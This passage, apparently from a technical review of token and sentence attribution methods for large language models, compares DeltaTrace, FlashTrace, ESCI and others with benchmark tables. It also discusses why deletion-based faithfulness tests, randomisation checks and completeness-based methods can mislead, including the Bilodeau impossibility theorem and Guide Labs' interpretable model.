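DeltaTrace compares the model's runs on the original and masked prompts. It uses each operation's average slope between the two runs, (h₁ − h₀)/(a₁ − a₀), where a is the operation's input and h its output, rather than the slope at the original input that an ordinary backward pass uses. For a product ab, it multiplies the change in each factor by the mean of the other. If a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 1 to 2, the product rises by 5, and DeltaTrace attributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 of this to a and 1 × 2 = 2 to b. The slopes at the original input would give 4 and 3, which add up to 7 rather than 5.

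This also handles saturation. For f = min(a + b, 1), with both inputs rising from 0 to 1, the sum rises by 2 and f by 1, so the average slope is 0.5 and each input gets 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer but needs many steps, while DeltaTrace takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The table compares deletion scores on Qwen3-8B, where lower is better:

| Task | Perturbation | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
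|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Retrieving eight values of one key | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Retrieving eight keys | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace also found more of the annotated evidence in every retrieval task. Of 48 HotpotQA questions, however, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts for 42, DeltaTrace for 41, and FlashTrace for 36.

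Liang and colleagues timed DeltaTrace and the one-pass version of FlashTrace on 16 examples. DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used up to 18.8 GB of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used up to 21.5 GB. Most of that memory held the model's weights. The difference in speed is too small to be a reason to choose one over the other. DeltaTrace suits questions about what supported or opposed the whole response, and FlashTrace suits questions about the answer alone.

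### When an API returns only text

ContextCite and leave-one-out can work through an API only if the API returns the probability of a response that the analyst supplies. If the API returns only text, MExGen generates a new response to each shortened prompt and compares it with the original response, for instance by the similarity of the two texts' embeddings or by a separate model's judgement of whether one text implies the other. Some of these comparisons gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities.

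*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, from August 2026, trains a separate explainer called ESCI on examples of the model's responses. One network learns to assign low "energy" to prompts and responses that belong together, and high energy to mismatched fragments or responses from other writers. A second network learns to select a few prompt sentences that fit a given response sentence, while the rest fit it poorly. Once trained, the explainer makes no further API calls.

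Training ESCI takes 20,000 calls. The paper compares this with a version of LIME that makes 1,000 calls per prompt, so ESCI makes up for its training calls after 20 prompts. But the test prompts average only about 15 sentences, and C-LIME would make 75 to 150 calls for a prompt of that length. Compared with C-LIME, ESCI would make up for its training calls after roughly 130 to 270 prompts.

The faithfulness results for Llama-3.1-8B come from biographies that the model wrote from lists of facts. Each number is the support for the original sentence when the model gets only the selected facts, minus the support when it gets only the remaining facts. Higher numbers are better.

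| Method | Logical implication | Text similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME beats ESCI on all three measures, and simple word matching beats ESCI on two. Word matching is unusually effective here because the biographies repeat the listed facts. The paper reports that ESCI outperforms the models' own explanations, but Gemma-2-9B's own explanation did better than ESCI on logical implication (0.289 against 0.228). GPT-4o-Mini is the only closed model among the three whose responses ESCI explains, and for that model the paper tests whether ESCI agrees with explanations from other language models, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. ESCI's main advantage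 is therefore its low cost on large numbers of similar prompts.

These text-only scores do not show which attention heads or experts produced an answer, because two models that always return the same text would get the same scores even if their internals differed. Removing a sentence and querying the API again can show that the sentence has a causal effect on the model's output, provided that the analyst repeats the query often enough to rule out random variation. ESCI supports a weaker claim because it never changes the prompt it is explaining. It identifies which prompt sentences usually occur with that kind of response, and the paper calls this observational rather than causal.

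### Can a small dense model stand in for an expert model?

AttriBoT's experiments used only dense models, so they do not settle this question. The large models were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and each proxy came from the same family as its large model.

A proxy may work well because it only has to reproduce how the probability of an answer depends on the text, and sentence-level effects depend largely on what the sentences say. But a dense proxy has no router, so it cannot reproduce jumps in the output caused by a change in expert selection when a sentence is removed. A large mixture-of-experts model may also have learned a fact in training that the small proxy can only get from the prompt. The proxy's attributions would then overstate the importance of the sentence containing that fact.

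The savings also differ from those for a dense model. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so an 8-billion-parameter proxy reduces computation by a factor of less than five, but it cuts the memory for weights from 1,342 GB to 16 GB and eliminates exchanges between devices.

An analyst can test a proxy by comparing its top paragraphs with those ranked highest by exact scores from the expert model. Computing exact paragraph scores for 20 prompts with 20 paragraphs each takes 420 passes through the expert model, with the router free to reselect experts. If the top paragraphs match, the analyst can use the proxy to shortlist spans on other prompts and rescore them with the expert model. If they do not match, hierarchical search on the expert model itself is safer. Either way, the proxy's scores cannot explain why the expert model's router selected particular experts.

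### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on access to the model's internals, then on how many spans need scores. The limit of 50 spans below is a rough guide, and more are practical with a fast model.

| Access | Task | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with memory for a backward pass | Tokens of a single prompt | Gradient or relevance scores |
| Weights, with memory for a backward pass | Tokens behind a long response | DeltaTrace or FlashTrace |
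| Attention weights or hidden states | Thousands of prompts on one model | AT2 |
| Probability of a supplied answer | Up to about 50 spans | Exact leave-one-out with a cache |
| Probability of a supplied answer | Hundreds of sentences | ContextCite or hierarchical search |
| Probability of a supplied answer | Hundreds of sentences on a very large model | Shortlist from a tested proxy, then rescoring |
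| Probability of a supplied answer | Words or phrases in a long text | MExGen |
| Text only | A few prompts | MExGen with text comparison |
| Text only | Thousands of similar prompts | ESCI, checked against deletions on a sample |

If a document contains repeated information, ContextCite is a better choice than leave-one-out, even when the exact leave-one-out scores are practical to compute. If the answer seems to depend on a combination of passages, the analyst can run ProxySPEX on the highest-scoring paragraphs.

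## Why faithfulness tests disagree and what they cannot show

Most comparisons of attribution methods rely on deletion tests, which remove tokens from the prompt and treat a fall in the target score as a sign that the model was using those tokens as evidence. But the score may fall only because a prompt with tokens removed is unlike the text in the model's training data.

### Lost evidence or a strange prompt

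Suppose removing "France" from "The capital of France is" lowers the logit of "Paris" by 4, with 3 due to the missing country and 1 due to the damaged sentence. The test measures only the total. Removing the marker that opens the user's turn might lower the logit by 5, although the marker contains no evidence about France. A method that ranked the marker first would get a better deletion score than one that ranked "France" first.

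Removing tokens in a random order also damages the prompt, so comparing against random orders cancels the harm that any removal would do. It doesn't cancel the extra harm from removing tokens that hold the format or grammar together. Shilpika and colleagues advise comparing methods only under identical perturbations, because the results depend on how the test removes tokens. This makes the comparison fairer, but the prompts are still unnatural.

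Researchers have proposed three main repairs, of which retraining is the most thorough. RemOve And Retrain (Hooker et al., 2019) masks the highest-scoring features in the data, trains a new model on the result and measures how much performance drops. Because the new model is trained on masked inputs, they are no longer outside its training distribution.

However, each combination of attribution method and cut-off needs its own training run, so five methods at five cut-offs take 25 runs. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, those runs would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours at an A100's peak speed. The result also describes the retrained models rather than the original. If two sentences state the same fact and the original model relied on the first, a model retrained without the first can learn to use the second. Its performance then stays level, so a correct attribution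 looks wrong.

A repair that takes less compute is to train one model on randomly masked inputs and use it for every test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* credits Madsen and colleagues (2024) with doing this during fine-tuning. This still requires updating the weights, which takes far more memory than attribution, and the fine-tuned model may behave differently from the one that produced the output. Random masks also differ from the masks in a deletion test. A deletion test with a good attribution removes all the important words at once, which masking a fifth of the tokens at random rarely does.

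The third repair softens the removal of tokens without changing the model. *Noiser* (2025) describes a version by Zhao and Aletras (2023) that randomly masks parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's attribution score. This needs only forward passes and uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. But a partly masked embedding is not a natural input either. In Huang and Chan's soft tests, each sample is an ordinary deletion of randomly chosen tokens.

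### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, the January version of their paper, show why soft tests favour methods that keep more text. Let s_i be token i's attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and H the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change:

Soft-NS = max(0, H_zero − H_kept) / H_zero

Soft-NC = H_removed / H_zero

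H_zero is the distance when every embedding is zero. H_kept and H_removed are the distances after keeping and removing tokens according to their scores. Soft-NS measures sufficiency, and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. Higher values are better for both.

The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method can improve its sufficiency just by giving higher scores. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives their squares, 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. The rankings are identical, but the first keeps 2 tokens on average and the second only 1.3.

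The corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise each method's scores s_i to a power α, set for each method so that the average of s_i^α equals a target share π. In the example with π = 0.5, α is 1 for the first method and ½ for the second, which makes their scores identical. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The table shows sufficiency on film reviews with Llama in the January version. The last two columns use different scales, so only the order within each column can be compared.

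| Method | Tokens kept before correction | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 19 | 0.091 | 0.384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 |

With the correction, attention weights rise from near the bottom to third place, and layer gradient × activation falls from third to last. But random scores stay second, so the amount of text cannot be the only reason they did well. In the revised version of the paper, random scores came last on average. Such a large reversal suggests that the metric is sensitive to details of the set-up.

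The comprehensiveness results in the January version are even odder. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, random attribution scores reached a comprehensiveness of 2.38 with Llama. A value of 1 means that the removal changed the prediction as much as zeroing the whole prompt, so removing some tokens apparently had more than twice the effect of removing all of them. One likely reason is that the denominator, H_zero, is small when the model's answer to an empty prompt happens to resemble its original answer, which makes any other change look large.

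Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method. In each layer, it computes the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention block's output, and scores token i by

max(0, Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic)

where v_ic is entry c of the token's value vector and w_c is the gradient for that entry. The weight λ_i is the similarity between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This replaces the softmax, which would concentrate the weight on a few tokens. The method then adds up the scores from several layers.

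Grad-ELLM's performance depends on the test. In the paper's January version, it has the best average sufficiency on both models, but in the revised version it is stronger on comprehensiveness. On Llama-3.1-70B, it narrowly leads attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.420 against 0.416) but ranks fifth of eight methods on sufficiency. In ordinary insertion tests on the two smaller models, it beats only random scores and ReAGent. Huang and Chan explain that its scores are spread over many tokens, so a little noise can change how the tokens rank. Switching to the ordinary softmax improved both deletion and insertion on the smaller Llama model.

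The soft tests may also overstate how well Grad-ELLM performs. For the revised results, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers that scored best on the π-Soft metrics themselves for each dataset and model. An analyst deciding which sentence to check first needs a good ranking, so the insertion and deletion results are more relevant.

### Agreement between methods

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, give a reason not to rely on agreement between attribution methods when faithfulness tests disagree. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from GPT-2. This network represents a model's internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, then attributed its output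 to the features with Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

Across 116 features, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" changed. The sizes of the scores correlated with the sizes of these changes at only 0.20 to 0.28, and no method reliably predicted whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower this difference.

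Part of this gap arises because the attributions explain the classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. This breaks Nguyen's rule that both must use the same target score. The experiment gives good reason not to treat agreement as proof, but it is weaker evidence against the methods themselves.

A second experiment used 100 sentence pairs with a known difference. Attribution identified the changed features well above chance (0.79, where 0.5 is chance) when the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment, but barely above chance (0.52) when they deleted the sentiment word. The deleted word's features are probably inactive in the edited sentence, which leaves these methods little to score.

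### Scrambling the weights

Randomisation checks avoid the problem of unnatural prompts by changing the model and leaving the input intact. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two of them in 2018. In the parameter check, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers, often layer by layer from the output down, and computes the attribution again. If the scores barely change, they cannot explain what the model learned. In the data check, the analyst trains a second model on shuffled labels and compares its attributions with the original model's.

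Guided backpropagation, a gradient method for image models, failed the parameter check. But Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both checks and still be useless in practice. For instance, a random-number generator seeded with the model's weights would pass.

The result of a randomisation test can also depend on how the analyst compares the scores from before and after randomisation. For example, if the scores 10, 11, 10 and 9 become 10, 9, 10 and 11, the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which suggests almost no change, but a rank correlation of −1, because their order is reversed.

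In practice, similarity measures can disagree about whether randomisation changed an explanation. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.963 for an image transformer's built-in explanation after full randomisation, but the overlap between the top tenth of image patches was 0.109, about the level expected by chance. Gradient-weighted attention rollout also kept a cosine near 1 while its ranking deteriorated, so the paper treats that method's strong deletion results with caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a variant of relevance propagation. After the last three feedforward layers of an image classifier were randomised, the rank correlation stayed near 1.00, and only a measure of visual structure showed a change.

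Such results are hard to interpret when layers are randomised from the output down. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation. Transformers may be especially prone to this because their residual connections carry each token's embedding past the randomised layers.

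These results come from image models, and there is much less evidence for token attributions in large language models. The closest result cited in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is from Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that random sparse autoencoders matched trained ones on two common tests, one of which involved editing the model's behaviour. The parameter check would be easy to run on token scores, because it needs only a scrambled copy of the weights and one more attribution per prompt. The data check would require training a second language model.

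### Inputs that the model uses but should not need

Even a faithful attribution can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the answer but help a model cancel noise. Suppose x₁ is the signal plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Gradients, relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give x₂ credit, although x₂ alone cannot help predict the answer.

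Crediting x₂ is correct when the question is about the model, because removing x₂ would change the output. It becomes an error only if the analyst concludes that x₂ is evidence for the answer.

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for a different kind of false credit. They added a feature that correlated with the model's output in the test inputs but not in training. For text, the feature was an extra word such as "peach". LIME and SHAP tended to give it importance, which Tan and colleagues count as an error because the model never learned to use it. But an unfamiliar word can still affect a prediction, so before calling the credit false, an analyst should remove the word and check that the output stays the same.

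### A theorem about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, prove a limit that no better test could remove. It applies under four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.
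- At least part of the baseline lies outside the small range of input values in question.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and continue in straight pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks can do this.

The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". The theorem states that

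specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

These are the guaranteed rates of being right when the first description is true and when the second is true. Their sum cannot exceed 100%, and a coin toss also achieves that sum.

A single input x that moves from a baseline of 0 to a value of 1 is enough to show why:

| Function | Complete score | Gradient at x = 1 | Effect of a slightly larger x |
|---|---|---|---|
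| x | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 | No change |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

With one input, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 in every row. The score therefore cannot show how a small increase in the input would change the output, but the plain gradient can. The example extends to more inputs because, by linearity, adding a separate function of another input leaves this score unchanged.

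The theorem does not cover token removal when the baseline is a single point. Removing a token changes it all the way to the baseline, which violates the third condition. In the table, setting x to 0 lowers every function by 1, the amount given by the score. Complete methods can still be wrong about the effect of removing an input when inputs interact, as in the earlier saturation example, min(a + b, 1).

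The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages. Take f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. A complete method gives a score of 0.36a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the signs disagree 25–50% of the time for a broad set of baselines, but this cannot hold for all of them, because with a single baseline at 0.8 the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

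Experiments on five tabular and three image datasets tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the model's output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The experiments included no language models.

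Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate the chance of detecting sensitivity with n random queries. Detecting an output change of 0.01 within an input range of 0.05 at 90% reliability takes about five queries for one feature and roughly 20,000 for ten features that vary together. Leave-one-out and ContextCite apply the same idea to text and remain practical because they test a limited set of removals.

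### Do expert models escape the theorem?

Nguyen concludes that the theorem does not cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because completeness, one of its premises, fails there. That failure means the theorem cannot be applied directly, but it does not make the scores any more informative.

Suppose a router switches experts at x = 0.25, and the new expert adds 2 to each function in the table above. The output then changes by 3, but Integrated Gradients leaves out the jump and still returns 1. Completeness therefore fails, and a score of 1 is still compatible with a rising, flat or falling function.

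A more formal argument also supports the worst-case conclusion. Some possible mixture-of-experts models have routers that never switch along the path, and Integrated Gradients is complete on those models. If this subset is rich enough to satisfy the fourth condition, it contains two models with the same scores and opposite local behaviour. Adding models that do switch cannot improve a guarantee that has to hold for every model. Freezing the routing makes the totals on OLMoE more accurate and also brings the method closer to the theorem's premises.

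The same caution applies to methods that deliberately give up completeness, which need their own evidence that they answer the user's question. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* calls completeness too restrictive and builds attributions from simple functions, keeping only linearity. Nguyen's deletion and insertion results provide some evidence of this kind for OLMoE, whether or not the theorem applies.

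### The case for training models to be attributable

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, argues that the underlying problem is ordinary training. Its authors include Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on randomisation checks. They define an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance (agreement) and training prepared the model for that intervention (validity).

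Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change to the input, which need not match the effect of removing a token. Perturbation methods replace tokens, but the replacements may be unlike anything in training, so the results may not be valid. Either kind of method may work on a particular model, but ordinary training doesn't ensure it.

The paper adds that two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations for the same input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It proposes averaging over many trained models, which is rarely possible with large language models. This instability matters less to someone investigating a single output, because if two models reached the same answer in different ways, their explanations should differ.

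Guide Labs' alternative is the masked diffusion model Steerling-8B, whose mask token serves as a trained baseline. Just before the output, a concept module containing 4% of the parameters splits each logit exactly into contributions from labelled concepts plus a remainder. In training runs spanning three orders of magnitude of computation, Guide Labs found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation.

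According to Guide Labs' paper, its guarantee covers specific questions and not the whole model. Guide Labs defines a token's score as the change in the logit when the mask replaces that token, which is leave-one-out with a better replacement. The score is exact for removing one token, but it does not predict the effect of removing two together. If two sentences state the same fact, both can score zero. The concept contributions are also exact, but they do not explain how the transformer computed the concepts from the prompt.

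Guide Labs builds models of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion that other models cannot be explained reliably. Nguyen also works there, but the OLMoE results support a reply to the company's argument. The rankings were useful despite large completeness errors, and the size of the error barely predicted how useful they were. An analyst can use an imperfect ranking to choose a few sentences and then test them directly. This works if the ranking finds good candidates often enough, even without a guarantee for every score.

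The validity objection still applies to the evidence for this reply, because deletion tests on OLMoE also use unnatural inputs. Replacing words in the prompt instead of deleting them reduces this problem. For example, changing "France" to "Spain" leaves an ordinary sentence, so if the answer changes from "Paris" to "Madrid", an unnatural input is not a plausible explanation.
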